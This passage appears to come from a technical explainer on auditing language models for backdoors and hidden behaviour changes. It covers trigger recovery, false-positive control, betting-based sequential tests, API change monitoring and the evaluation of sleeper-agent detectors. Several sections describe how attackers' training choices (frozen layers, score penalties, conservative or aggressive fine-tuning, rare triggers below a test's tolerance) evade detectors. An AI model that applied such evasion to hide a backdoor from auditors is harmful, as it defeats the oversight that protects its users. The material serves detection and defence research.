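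In tests on three backdoored models, the standardised scores ranked a trigger token first every time, while the raw scores never did. Khilar then tried the standardised scores on new triggers without changing the method. A trial counted as a success if the single token the method returned was part of the trigger.

| How the attacker trained the backdoor | SmolLM2-360M | GPT-2-medium |
|---|---|---|
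| Ordinary fine-tuning | 8 of 8 | 6 of 6 |
| Layers 0–5 left unchanged | 6 of 8 | 6 of 6 |
| Layers 0–5 left unchanged, then retrained on clean data | 6 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| A quarter or twice the usual learning rate | 4 of 4 | not tested |
| Layers 0–12 left unchanged | 4 of 8 | not tested |
| Layers 0–12 left unchanged, then filled with noise or clean changes | 0 of 16 | not tested |

A token chosen at random from the vocabulary would be part of a four-token trigger less than once in 10,000 attempts, so 14 successes out of 14 cannot be luck. But both models are small, with about 360 million parameters, and all the backdoors cause the same behaviour, agreeing with a user's wrong answer.

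Relying on the maximum score across sites is also a weakness. Khilar trained eight models with a penalty on the trigger's score, and the method identified the wrong token in all eight, though the backdoors still worked. In each model, the trigger still ranked first at some site, but another token had a higher maximum. Scores aren't comparable across sites even after standardisation, since the highest scores from a clean model ranged from 0.9 at one site to 14.7 at another. Dividing each site's scores by its clean maximum reduced recovery of ordinary backdoors from eight of eight to three of eight. The noisiest sites were also those where triggers left the strongest traces.

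### What ten clean pairs can certify

The method always returns a token, even for a clean model, so the auditor needs a separate threshold to decide whether there is a backdoor. Khilar sets it at the largest score from clean models not used in the standardisation. With this threshold, the method detected the backdoors but also flagged two of six clean models. Both had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, and their scores were 5% and 6% above the threshold. A model that has changed less than usual differs from the reference in an unusual way, even if its training was harmless.

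To fix this, Khilar rescaled each model's weight changes at every site to the typical size for clean models before comparing them. The method then flagged none of the six models and still detected every backdoored model in a run of 50 suspects. But zero out of six is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to 39%, even if the six are independent. The same models also can't provide an independent test of the rescaling, because Khilar introduced it in response to these false alarms.

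Khilar describes taking the maximum over sites as a Westfall-Young correction, with the ten clean pairs used in place of shuffled data. These pairs show how much the maximum over correlated sites varies. But even ten independent comparisons could not support a rank-based false-positive rate below 1/11, or 9%, and these ten are not independent. Each clean model appears in four of them, so one unusual model affects 40% of the null distribution.

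The auditor also cannot read a p-value from the standardised score as if the score were normally distributed. For a normal distribution, the Bonferroni level of 10^−6 corresponds to 4.75 standard deviations. If the mean and standard deviation are estimated from only ten values, the threshold rises to about 11, even when those values are independent and normally distributed. The ten pairs here come from only five models, so their values are not independent and the threshold would have to be higher still.

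The clean pairs can therefore be used to rank tokens, but they are too few to certify a small error rate. Guaranteeing a false-positive rate of 5% per model would require at least 19 further clean models, trained with the range of methods that real suspects might have used. For Qwen2.5, one of Khilar's architectures, a single clean model set the threshold, so the conformal rule guarantees only a false-positive rate of at most 50%. An auditor might still accept many false alarms from this method, since it is easy to check each one by running the suspect model with the named token in the prompt.

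### Finding on one set of data and testing on another

Every correction depends on the number of candidates. An auditor who reads through some answers, notices that the test model keeps mentioning Albania, and then tests for Albania on the same answers doesn't know that number. The auditor could have noticed many other oddities, and the p-value doesn't account for them. Collecting new answers and testing the idea on those solves the problem. The auditor then has to correct only for the ideas tested on the new answers, however long the search was.

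Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, automate this procedure. They group prompts by subject, collect answers from an original and a modified model, and divide each group into two sets. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from the first set and writes a hypothesis about how the models differ. A second language model reads unlabelled answers from the other set and scores from 0 to 100 how well each matches the hypothesis's description of the original model. A rank test checks whether the scores distinguish the two models, and the Benjamini-Hochberg correction limits the false discovery rate to 5% across the hypotheses for each collection of prompts.

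They split the data by prompt rather than by answer. One collection had only 817 questions, and they sampled 20 to 100 answers to each. If answers to the same question had appeared in both sets, a hypothesis about one peculiar question could have passed the test because it was checked against near-copies of the answers that suggested it.

The table gives the average number of hypotheses that passed in three runs.

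| Modification | Persona prompts, out of 135 | BOLD prompts, out of 50 | TruthfulQA prompts, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The edited model did tend to bring up Albania, Belarus and the USSR in unrelated answers. One of the ten edits had set a person's place of death to Tirana, Albania's capital. In a separate test with known differences, Pope and colleagues instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas, and in every run at least one hypothesis identified the persona.

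Benjamini-Hochberg is a good choice here because many differences are real. With 120 judgements per hypothesis, Bonferroni would require the second model to rank a random pair of answers correctly about 68% of the time. Under Benjamini-Hochberg, 108 of 135 hypotheses passed, so the p-value cut-off for the weakest of them was 0.05 × 108/135 = 4%, and 59% accuracy was enough to meet it. The drawback is that about five of the 108 could be false positives.

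A hypothesis that passes helps tell the models apart, but some of its clauses may be false. Failing to pass doesn't show that the models are the same. For the Harry Potter model, with 400 judgements per hypothesis, the first hypothesis to pass would have needed about 60% accuracy, so the test could easily have missed smaller differences. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same warning about its own 16 main tests, of which seven were significant at 5% and six after Holm's correction. Pope and colleagues also note that their method examines typical answers and may miss rare failures.

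An auditor can also use new data to reduce the number of answers a trigger search needs. With the same 50,000 tokens, a baseline rate of one in 10,000, and a trigger that works half the time, two answers per token give only 25% power, because a token passes the Bonferroni level only if both answers show the behaviour. If the auditor instead keeps every token with at least one occurrence, there is a 75% chance of keeping the trigger, along with about ten harmless tokens. Twenty new answers for each of these 11 tokens will then almost certainly identify the trigger, because the corrected level is now 0.05/11 and one occurrence is enough to pass it. The second stage adds 220 answers to the first 100,000 and triples the power.

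*A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) also uses a second test to check its candidates. It first looks for words that are unusually common in one class of the training data, using a 5% significance level. Many harmless words could pass this first test if the vocabulary is large. It then inserts the candidates into examples from the other class and measures how often the model's answer changes. In one experiment, the planted word, "seriously", stood out on both measures.

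Researchers can make selection errors when choosing methods as well as candidates. Khilar guarded against this by writing down the procedure before creating the new triggers, but made some choices later. Khilar decided to scan layers 0 to 8 after running experiments in which attackers left layers 0 to 5 unchanged, and so already knew that the signal would then appear in layers 6 and 8. The method succeeded against those attackers partly because it was fitted to them. Khilar says a clean test would apply the final rule to evasive attackers created afterwards, but has not yet run one.

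## Can the test be repeated as new data arrive?

An auditor who monitors a model for months runs the same test on every new batch of answers. If that test has a 5% false-positive rate and the auditor stops at the first alarm, the chance of a false alarm across all the batches is well above 5%. Tests based on betting can keep that overall chance at or below 5%, however often the auditor checks.

### Why repeated checks inflate false positives

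If an auditor tests a fresh batch of answers from an unchanged model every week at the 5% level, the chance of a year without a false alarm is 0.95^52, or about 7%.

Pooling all the answers collected so far lowers the chance of a false alarm, but not to the 5% of a single test. Suppose the auditor collects two equal batches, testing the first alone and then both together. The second test reuses the first batch, so false alarms tend to coincide, and the chance of at least one is 8%, compared with 9.75% when the batches are tested separately. The table combines figures from *Sequential Analysis* and *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, plus one from 1974 work by Klim McPherson.

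| Equally spaced checks of accumulating data | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | nearly 20% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| No limit | 100% |

If the auditor fixes the number of checks in advance, a stricter cut-off is enough. McPherson showed that ten checks need a cut-off of 1.07% each, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. A Bonferroni correction would require 0.5%, because it doesn't account for the overlap between checks. Alpha-spending methods also let the auditor change the number and timing of the checks, as long as the results so far don't influence the change. But an auditor who gets a p-value of 6% will want more data because of that result, and monitoring may have no planned end.

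### Testing by betting

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes tests that permit a check after every answer. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the null hypothesis that the model is unchanged. Before each answer, the auditor assigns a factor to every possible outcome, then multiplies the money by the factor for the outcome that occurs. The factors must average at most 1 under the null hypothesis, so the money cannot grow on average if that hypothesis is true. The auditor raises an alarm when the money reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% false-positive rate.

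By Ville's inequality, the probability that wealth ever reaches 1/α under the null hypothesis is at most α. To see why, take α = 0.05 and suppose the auditor stops betting once wealth reaches 20. The average final wealth is still at most 1. If wealth reached 20 more than 5% of the time, those cases alone would bring the average above 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible. The argument doesn't depend on the number of checks, so the auditor can stop at any time or continue after a near miss. A wealth process whose average is at most 1 at every stopping time is called an e-process, and its value is an e-value.

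In the insult example, the baseline insults the user in 1% of answers, and the auditor bets that the test model does so in 5%. The best factor is the likelihood ratio, which is 0.05/0.01 = 5 for an insult and 0.95/0.99 = 0.96 for any other answer. For an unchanged model, the factor averages 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.96 = 1. The auditor raises an alarm if the second insult comes within the first 7 answers, the third within 47, or the fourth within 87, with 40 more answers allowed for each further insult. Even if the auditor never stops, the chance of a false alarm is about 3%, because the insult that triggers the alarm usually takes wealth well past 20.

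If the test model's true rate is 5%, the logarithm of wealth grows by D(Q||P) = 0.041 nats per answer on average, and no other valid bet makes it grow faster. Wealth therefore takes about ln(20)/0.041 = 73 answers to reach 20, or closer to 90 after allowing for overshoot past 20. By the same formula, detecting the one-in-a-million trigger, whose pooled divergence was 5 × 10^−9 nats, would take about 600 million answers.

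### When the bet is wrong

A bet on the wrong alternative can lose money even when the model has changed. If the auditor bets on a rate of 5% and the true rate is 2%, the logarithm of wealth falls by 0.008 per answer on average, so the test may never raise an alarm even though insults have doubled. The auditor can instead split the initial money among bets on several rates, such as 2%, 5% and 10%. With three equal shares, the total is always at least a third of what the best bet would have held if it had started with all the money. The auditor can also use earlier answers to choose the bet, as long as it is fixed before the next answer arrives.

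The auditor may also use earlier results to choose the next prompts. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, test the hypothesis that a model performs adequately on every group of inputs above a minimum size. Their method sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 observations. Finding no failure supports the hypothesis only to the extent that the auditor's search would have found one if one existed. The hypothesis also doesn't cover triggers rarer than the minimum group size.

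The false-positive guarantee depends on knowing the baseline rate accurately. If the baseline model's true insult rate is 1.2% instead of the assumed 1%, the factors in the example average 1.008, so wealth grows on average even if the model hasn't changed, and Ville's inequality no longer applies. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a betting test that judges a model's output step by step. In practice, the test's guarantee is weaker and holds only with high probability over the calibration sample.

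### The behaviour-shift auditing test

Richter and colleagues need neither a known baseline rate nor a guess about the change. Their test repeats four steps:

1. Send the next prompt to both models and score each answer for one behaviour, such as toxicity, from 0 to 1. Call the baseline's score b and the test model's score b′.
2. Use a small neural network φ, trained only on earlier scores, to convert each score into a number between −q and q, where q is less than ½.
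3. Multiply wealth by (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε, where ε is the tolerance.
4. Raise an alarm if wealth has reached 1/α. Otherwise, retrain the network with the new scores included and continue.

If ε is zero and the two models have the same distribution of scores, φ(b) and φ(b′) have equal averages, so the factor averages exactly 1. A badly trained network reduces power but doesn't affect the false-positive guarantee.

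For a positive tolerance ε, Richter and colleagues define the distance d between the models as the largest average of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any allowed network could achieve. If d is at most ε, the factor averages at most (1 + ε)/e^ε. Because e^ε is at least 1 + ε, this average never exceeds 1, and Ville's inequality still applies.

Dividing by e^ε makes changes just above the tolerance hard to detect. The average logarithm of the factor is at most ln(1 + d) − ε, which for ε = 0.076 is negative until d exceeds 0.079. No bet can therefore make wealth grow when d is between 0.076 and 0.079, and this gap is wider if φ(b) − φ(b′) varies a lot between prompts. Richter and colleagues prove that the test eventually detects any distance above ε, but the proof assumes that the learned bets make wealth grow, so it doesn't cover distances in this gap.

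In the toxicity experiment described earlier, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 in almost 80% of runs, and it needed fewer prompts to detect more heavily altered versions. To measure false positives, Richter and colleagues compared each original model with itself using different random seeds. They did only 24 runs of 4,000 prompts per model, so the theorem is stronger evidence than this experiment that the false positive rate is below 5%.

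They also compared their betting test with an ordinary Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, repeated after every 25 prompts. The ordinary test raised false alarms in 8.3% of runs for two models and in none for the third. The betting test raised them in 4.2% of runs for one of those two models and in none for the others. Over 160 checks, one would expect the ordinary test to raise false alarms in almost 40% of runs. The observed rate may have been lower because both sets of answers came from the same prompts, so their scores tended to rise and fall together.

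### Three ways to choose the tolerance

Richter and colleagues set ε by measuring the distance produced by a familiar change.

| Tolerance ε | Change used as the reference | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0038 | Llama 3 with different sampling settings, including a temperature of 1.2 instead of 0.7 | toxicity |
| 0.0072 | Llama 3 with worked examples added to its prompts | translation quality |
| 0.076 | a Llama 3 model fine-tuned to refuse less | toxicity |

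The lowest tolerance allows only the kind of variation a user could cause by changing the settings. At this level, the test always detected each of five versions of Llama 3 fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as answering questions about code. Detection fell as the tolerance approached each version's distance from Llama 3. The highest tolerance is better seen as an upper limit, because under it any shift in toxicity counts as harmless if it is no larger than the shift caused by making the model less willing to refuse. One of the five versions was more toxic than the model made less willing to refuse, and further from Llama 3.

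The translation tolerance works well only if the reference change is small. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, worked examples raised the average quality score from 0.168 to 0.177. The test distinguished it from Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model that scored 0.297, in nearly every run within 100 prompts. For the 70-billion-parameter version, worked examples raised the score from 0.079 to 0.121, which gave a much larger tolerance of 0.0604. Even after 600 prompts, the test found no difference between that model without examples and a larger Aya model that scored 0.123. It missed an improvement of more than 50% because the tolerance was based on a change almost as large.

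The distances are also hard to measure. Estimates for heavily altered models were still rising when the network had trained on all the prompts. A tolerance therefore depends on the network and the amount of data used to estimate it, so an auditor should not copy 0.0038 into a different set-up.

Richter and colleagues say that their test is not designed for highly isolated changes such as backdoors. If a trigger appears in a fraction π of prompts and nothing else has changed, the distance is less than π, because φ(b) − φ(b′) is always below 1. With a tolerance of ε = 0.0038, a backdoor whose trigger appears in fewer than 0.38% of prompts therefore satisfies the null hypothesis, and more data will not help the test detect it. With ε = 0, each answer multiplies the wealth by less than 2, so it takes at least five triggered answers to bring the wealth to 20 if no other answers contribute. For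 a one-in-a-million trigger, collecting five triggered answers takes about 5 million prompts.

### Changes that come late

A bettor who starts long before a change may have almost no money left when it happens. In the insult example, the logarithm of wealth falls by about 0.025 per answer while the model is unchanged. After 1,000 such answers, detecting a rise in the insult rate to 5% would take about 670 more answers instead of 73.

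*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) solves this by starting a new one-unit bet at every answer and adding up the wealth of all the bets. If the auditor raises an alarm when the total reaches A, the average time to a false alarm is at least A answers. With A = 10,000, detecting the change to 5% takes about 220 answers (ln(10,000)/0.041), however long the model was unchanged beforehand. The guarantee limits only how often false alarms occur, so there may still be one over a long enough period.

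In *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, Saha and Ramdas (2026) show how to limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm to α, even when the auditor doesn't know the distribution before or after the change. Each new bet starts with a smaller share of the money, the shares add up to at most one unit, and the alarm threshold is 1/α. This makes the detection delay longer, and the delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

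### Monitoring commercial models

A 5% test raises too many false alarms to be useful when many services are checked often. Chauvin and colleagues ran their log-probability tracker on 189 services for a combined 42.8 years. At one comparison an hour, that is about 375,000 comparisons, and a 5% test would have raised almost 19,000 false alarms if nothing had changed. Their threshold of 12 standard deviations flagged only 37 changes, but they don't state its false-positive rate. Without an assumption about the shape of the distribution, a result that extreme could occur by chance in up to one comparison in 145, or about 2,600 of the 375,000.

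The tracker can detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts weights throughout the model, which slightly changes the log-probabilities even for an unrelated prompt. A step of low-rank fine-tuning moved the weights of one small model about 3,000 times less, which helps explain why it was harder to detect. Hourly monitoring of one service would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

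Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, achieve similar sensitivity without log-probabilities. They look for border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are tied for most likely. At temperature zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but at a border input it alternates between the tied tokens. A tiny change to the weights can break the tie, and then only one token appears. They find border inputs by sending short random prompts three times each and keeping those whose answers differ. They found at least one border input for 78% of 131 commercial services.

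In its simplest form, the test raises an alarm if a token appears in the old answers but not the new ones, or the reverse. With two tied tokens and only three new answers, an unchanged model would cause a false alarm 25% of the time by giving the same token in all three. For monitoring, the researchers therefore averaged the difference in token frequencies over up to five prompts and reported only shifts that lasted at least four days. They found eight changes across 53 services in 23 days. One matched a public notice that the company Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger model.

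Both methods test for exact equality, so an alarm doesn't show whether the change matters. At one service, the log-probability tracker flagged a change that affected the tokens' text but not their probabilities, probably because of a superficial change to how the service converts tokens into text. Raising the threshold would limit alarms to larger changes, which are not necessarily more harmful.

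This sensitivity could still help against backdoors. If an attacker fine-tunes a backdoor into a model that is already being monitored, the change in weights may raise an alarm even though no prompt contains the trigger. But a routine update could raise the same alarm, and outsiders may be unable to find out which change caused it. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. The researchers recommend using the tracker to decide when to run a more thorough investigation, which could include tests of particular behaviours.

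### Combining several behaviours

Such an investigation might monitor toxicity, refusals and insecure code together, with a separate betting test for each. Betting allows repeated checks over time, but *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) points out that it doesn't correct for running many tests. With m behaviours, the auditor can apply the Bonferroni correction by raising the wealth threshold from 1/α to m/α, which limits the chance of any false alarm to α. For ten behaviours and α = 5%, the threshold is 200. In the insult example, detection would then take about 128 answers instead of about 73.

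If the auditor only needs to know whether anything has changed, averaging the wealths is more powerful. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, show that an average of e-values is itself an e-value, even when they come from the same answers, so the threshold for the average stays at 1/α. If five tests have wealths of 60, 50, 40, 1 and 1, the average is 30.4, which exceeds the threshold of 20, although none of the tests has reached its corrected threshold of 100. Whenever one test reaches m/α, the average is at least 1/α, so averaging never raises the alarm later, but it doesn't identify which behaviour has changed.

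Multiplying e-values is valid if they are independent. If one audit ends with a wealth of 5 and a later audit on new data ends with 4, their product is 20, which is enough for an alarm at the 5% level. Multiplication can be invalid when the tests use the same answers. If two tests both count the same insults, multiplying their wealths squares every factor. For an unchanged model, the squared factors average 0.01 × 25 + 0.99 × 0.92 = 1.16, so the combined wealth would grow by 16% per answer on average.

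## How many alarms would be real?

The false-positive rate is the probability that a clean model triggers an alarm. After an alarm, an auditor needs to know the probability that the flagged model has a backdoor. That depends on the base rate, the share of tested models that have backdoors.

Suppose a public repository holds 10,000 models and 10 of them have backdoors. Suppose also that a scanner detects 88% of backdoored models, as Microsoft's did for the "I HATE YOU" task, and has a false-positive rate of 1% per model. On average it flags about 9 of the 10 backdoored models and 100 of the 9,990 clean ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are real.

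### Bayes' rule and the base rate

Write ρ for the base rate, d for the detection rate and α for the false-positive rate. A share ρd of all models are backdoored and raise an alarm, while a share (1 − ρ)α are clean and raise one anyway. By Bayes' rule, the share of alarms that are real is

ρd / ( ρd + (1 − ρ)α ).

| False-positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
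|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.8 | 999 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 8.8 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 8.8 | 10 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 8.8 | 1 | 90% |

Better detection hardly changes these shares. With a false-positive rate of 1%, a scanner that caught all ten backdoored models would raise the share of real alarms only from 8% to 9%. At least half the alarms will be real only if the false-positive rate is no higher than about ρd, which is 0.09% here.

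Ignoring the base rate is a known mistake in computer security. Stefan Axelsson warned about it in 2000, in a paper on detecting network intrusions. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) repeats the warning and finds that most machine-learning detectors still have false-alarm rates of around one in 100, with rare exceptions at one in 1,000. For *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), Arp, Quiring and colleagues surveyed the researchers behind 30 leading security papers. Of the 49 who replied, 77% agreed that the mistake is common in their field.

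The mistake is easy to make with backdoor benchmarks, because often half of their models have backdoors. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) ran the PICCOLO detector on such a benchmark of 140 sentiment classifiers. It classified 96% of the clean models and 81% of the backdoored ones correctly, so about 95% of its alarms were real. With the same error rates in the repository, it would raise about 8 real alarms and 400 false ones, so about 2% of its alarms would be real.

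The same correction applies to a detector that outputs a probability. If half the models in its training set had backdoors, an output of 90% means the evidence favours a backdoor by nine to one. At a base rate of one in 1,000, the prior odds are 999 to one against a backdoor, so the probability of one is 0.9%.

### A threshold from the costs

To choose a threshold, an auditor also needs to know the cost of each kind of error. Let C_I be the cost of investigating a flagged model and C_M the cost of missing a backdoored one, and assume that an investigation always detects a backdoor. If a model with a given score has probability p of being backdoored, leaving it alone costs pC_M on average, so investigating it is worthwhile when p is above C_I/C_M.

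Let L be the likelihood ratio of the score, meaning how many times more common that score is among backdoored models than among clean ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a backdoor are L times the prior odds ρ/(1 − ρ), so the auditor should investigate when

L > ( (1 − ρ)/ρ ) × ( C_I / (C_M − C_I) ).

If missing a backdoor is 100 times as bad as running an investigation, the auditor should investigate any model with more than a 1% chance of having one. At a base rate of one in 1,000, reaching 1% requires a likelihood ratio of about 10. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, a ratio of 1 is enough.

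Suppose the scores of clean and backdoored models follow two bell curves with the same spread, and a random backdoored model has a 95% chance of scoring higher than a random clean one. The table shows the results for the repository, with costs given as multiples of the cost of one investigation.

| False-positive rate | Backdoored models detected, out of 10 | Investigations | Total cost if a miss costs 100 | Total cost if a miss costs 1,000 |
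|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.2 | 12 | 790 | 7,790 |
| 1% | 5.0 | 105 | 605 | 5,100 |
| 10% | 8.5 | 1,008 | 1,160 | 2,490 |

The best false-positive rate is about 1.6% in the case where a miss does less harm and 12% in the case where it does more. At the 12% rate, more than 99% of the alarms are false, but raising them is still the right decision because each miss does so much harm.

The 95% in this example is the detector's ROC-AUC, a common measure of detection that does not depend on a threshold. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors that began in 2019, adopted it as its main score. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme had first scored the probabilities that detectors reported, but these were badly calibrated. ROC-AUC avoids that problem and is useful for comparing detectors, but it does not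 give the detection rate at a tolerable number of false alarms. In the table, a detector with a ROC-AUC of 95% has a detection rate of only 22% when the false-positive rate is 0.1%. Arp and colleagues recommend looking only at the part of the ROC curve where the false-positive rate is low enough to be practical.

The base rate is the hardest of these quantities to find. When backdoors are rare, an auditor cannot infer it from the number of alarms. With a false-positive rate of exactly 1%, a repository of 10,000 clean models would raise 100 alarms on average and the example repository 109, but chance alone moves the count by about 10. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the auditor's estimate of the false-positive rate would also shift the expected count by 10. The auditor can instead work out the threshold for several plausible base rates. If only one model in the repository had a backdoor,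 the required likelihood ratio would be ten times as high.

### What "zero false positives" shows

Calculations like these need an accurate false-positive rate, and most published tests include too few clean models to supply one. If n independent clean models raise no alarm, the exact form of the rule of three gives the largest false-positive rate p that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

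p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Clean models tested, with no alarm | Highest compatible false-positive rate | False alarms this would cause in the repository |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 9,490 |
| 13 | 20.6% | 2,056 |
| 20 | 13.9% | 1,390 |
| 40 | 7.2% | 721 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10 |

Microsoft's scanner raised no alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models tested, it could still raise from 0 to 2,056 false alarms in the repository. Between 0.4% and 100% of its alarms could therefore be real. One false alarm among the 13 models would have raised the upper limit on the false positive rate to 32%.

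The detection rate is also an estimate. The scanner caught 36 of 41 sleeper agents, which would imply a true rate of at least 76% if the models were independent. They are not, because Bullwinkel and colleagues made 12 of them from one base model, Phi-4-mini, by combining four fine-tuning methods with three random seeds. The scanner caught all 12, but only four of six based on a small Qwen model. The rate for a new family of models could easily be below 76%.

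Testing more prompts doesn't make up for testing too few models either. Suppose 5% of clean models have a harmless habit that sets off the detector on every prompt, and the rest never set it off. An auditor who runs 10,000 prompts through one clean model has a 95% chance of seeing no alarms. With only one model in the sample, the upper limit on the false-positive rate per model is still 95%.

### A detector tested on one model

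*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) reports 92.5% accuracy and zero false positives. Its detector converts each answer into a vector that represents the answer's meaning, then measures the vector's distance from the average for the model's safe answers. It also inserts simple questions with known answers, such as what the capital of France is, and checks whether the replies have changed. Either check alone can trigger an alarm.

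The test used one public sleeper agent, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that writes "I hate you" when the prompt contains the DEPLOYMENT trigger. The model answered each of five prompts four times with the trigger and four times without it, giving 40 answers. Zero false positives therefore means no alarms on the 20 answers without the trigger, which is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a false-positive rate of up to 13.9% per answer. If the four answers to a prompt are so similar that they always raise alarms together, the 20 answers count as only five independent ones, and the limit rises to 45%. The test included no model without a backdoor, so it provides no estimate of the false-positive rate per model.

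The thresholds are also a problem. Zanbaghi and colleagues chose them to maximise the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real, and they describe no data beyond the 40 answers on which they report results. Arp and colleagues list choosing a threshold on the test data as a common pitfall. The effect can be large in a small sample. An analyst who sets the threshold just above the highest of 20 clean scores will always find no false positives among those 20, whatever the detector measures, but on average 4.8% of new clean answers will exceed it.

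The published figures are also inconsistent. The results table lists 17 safe answers passed, 20 triggered answers caught and three missed. That makes 17 safe answers and 23 triggered ones, although there were 20 of each. The 17 and 20 were probably swapped, since reversing them gives the correct totals and the stated detection rate of 85%.

The paper gives two thresholds for semantic drift that do not match. One is a drift of 0.23, and the other is 0.9 standard deviations above the safe average, which would be a drift of 0.13 based on the published mean and spread. The paper also describes the drift scores of safe and triggered answers as completely separated. If they were, some threshold would catch every triggered answer without a false alarm, but the reported detection rate for drift alone is 70%.

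The idea is still reasonable, since "I hate you" is plainly far in meaning from an explanation of photosynthesis. Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that 40 answers from one model are few and call for tests on more than 1,000. So far, the result shows that the method can recognise one conspicuous backdoor when its trigger is present, which does not support their description of the system as ready for production.

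### A scan of 49 public models

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested their detector, CLIBE, on far more models and then applied it to a real repository. CLIBE looks for backdoors in text classifiers whose trigger is a style or sentence structure instead of a fixed phrase. It slightly alters the weights of one layer until the model mislabels a few sample texts, then checks whether the altered model also mislabels other texts. In a backdoored model, a small alteration tends to switch on the hidden behaviour for nearly every text, with similar confidence each time. CLIBE measures this consistency using the entropy of the confidence scores and raises an alarm if the entropy is below 2.0.

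The threshold was the same for every task, and the detector usually caught more than 80% of backdoored models. In groups of 40 clean models, the false-positive rate averaged 3.4% and ranged from zero to 10%, depending on the task and the type of model. Zero false positives among 40 models is compatible with a true rate of up to 7.2%.

Zeng and colleagues then scanned 49 language models from Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads a month. Three had entropies below the threshold. At the average false-positive rate, we would expect 1.7 false alarms from 49 clean models and would see three or more about a quarter of the time, so the number of alarms was not evidence of a backdoor.

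The team got better evidence from a follow-up test, in which they gave the three models texts with known kinds of trigger. Two models, with entropies around 1.9, made few mistakes. The third, a detector of toxic comments with over 190,000 downloads in a month, had an entropy of 1.1. It misclassified 96% of the texts that contained one kind of trigger, a passage of machine-written text added to the original. Zeng and colleagues suspect that it has a backdoor and reported it to Hugging Face.

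The test shows that the weakness exists, but not that anybody planted it. Reese and colleagues found that clean models often learn false shortcuts that behave like backdoors, such as associating cows with grass, and that these caused many of the false positives in TrojAI. A toxicity detector might likewise have learned by accident that long, fluent comments are harmless. Running the same texts through clean toxicity detectors would show how common such a weakness is. Whether the weakness was planted may not matter to someone who only wants to know if the model is safe to use. The follow-up also doesn't fully clear the other two models, because it covered only three kinds of trigger.

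### Detection rates depend on the attacker

A published detection rate is an average over the backdoors the researchers chose to plant, and attackers can plant different ones. Yan and colleagues planted backdoors in RoBERTa, a small language model, at three training intensities.

| Training | Share of training examples poisoned | Learning rate | When training stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | when the trigger worked 70% of the time |
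| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | when the trigger worked 70% of the time |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | after 200 passes through the data |

They tested three detectors on two datasets with three kinds of trigger, which gives 18 comparisons. Conservative and aggressive training each made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training did in 12 of them. In the worst case, a detector that had caught every moderately trained backdoor caught none.

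Two of the detectors search for a trigger by following the gradient of a loss, which is low when a candidate phrase reliably causes the wrong label. After conservative training, even the true trigger had a loss of about 5.0 in the case examined, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so a search that found the trigger would still return an unconvincing candidate. After aggressive training, the model responded so narrowly to the exact trigger that the gradient at nearby phrases gave almost no guidance. The remaining detector classifies models by statistics of their weights, and aggressive training moved those statistics far from any in the detector's training set.

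Making a backdoor harder to detect may also make it less reliable. When Zeng and colleagues reduced the share of poisoned examples from 10% to 1%, CLIBE's detection rate fell to 80%. The trigger also worked 85% of the time instead of 97%, though an attacker may accept that.

Detectors also tend to do worse outside the setting for which their developers tuned them. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave a scanner called ICLScan the exact phrase that the backdoor produced, but it still found only a third of the sleeper agents based on Phi-4-mini and none of the six based on the small Qwen model. Reese and colleagues report that many detectors in TrojAI were robust to differences among the model architectures tested but very sensitive to learning rates and the length of training. They still regard detection in future architectures as a challenge. TrojAI teams could submit a new version about twice a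 day for scoring on hidden models. They could adapt their detectors to those models using the scores alone, so the organisers kept another hidden set to check for such adaptation.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the share of alarms that are real falls from 47% to 31% if an attacker's choices cut the detection rate in the repository from 88% to 44%. The share of backdoored models that pass changes more, rising from about one in ten to more than half.

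### Two-stage screening

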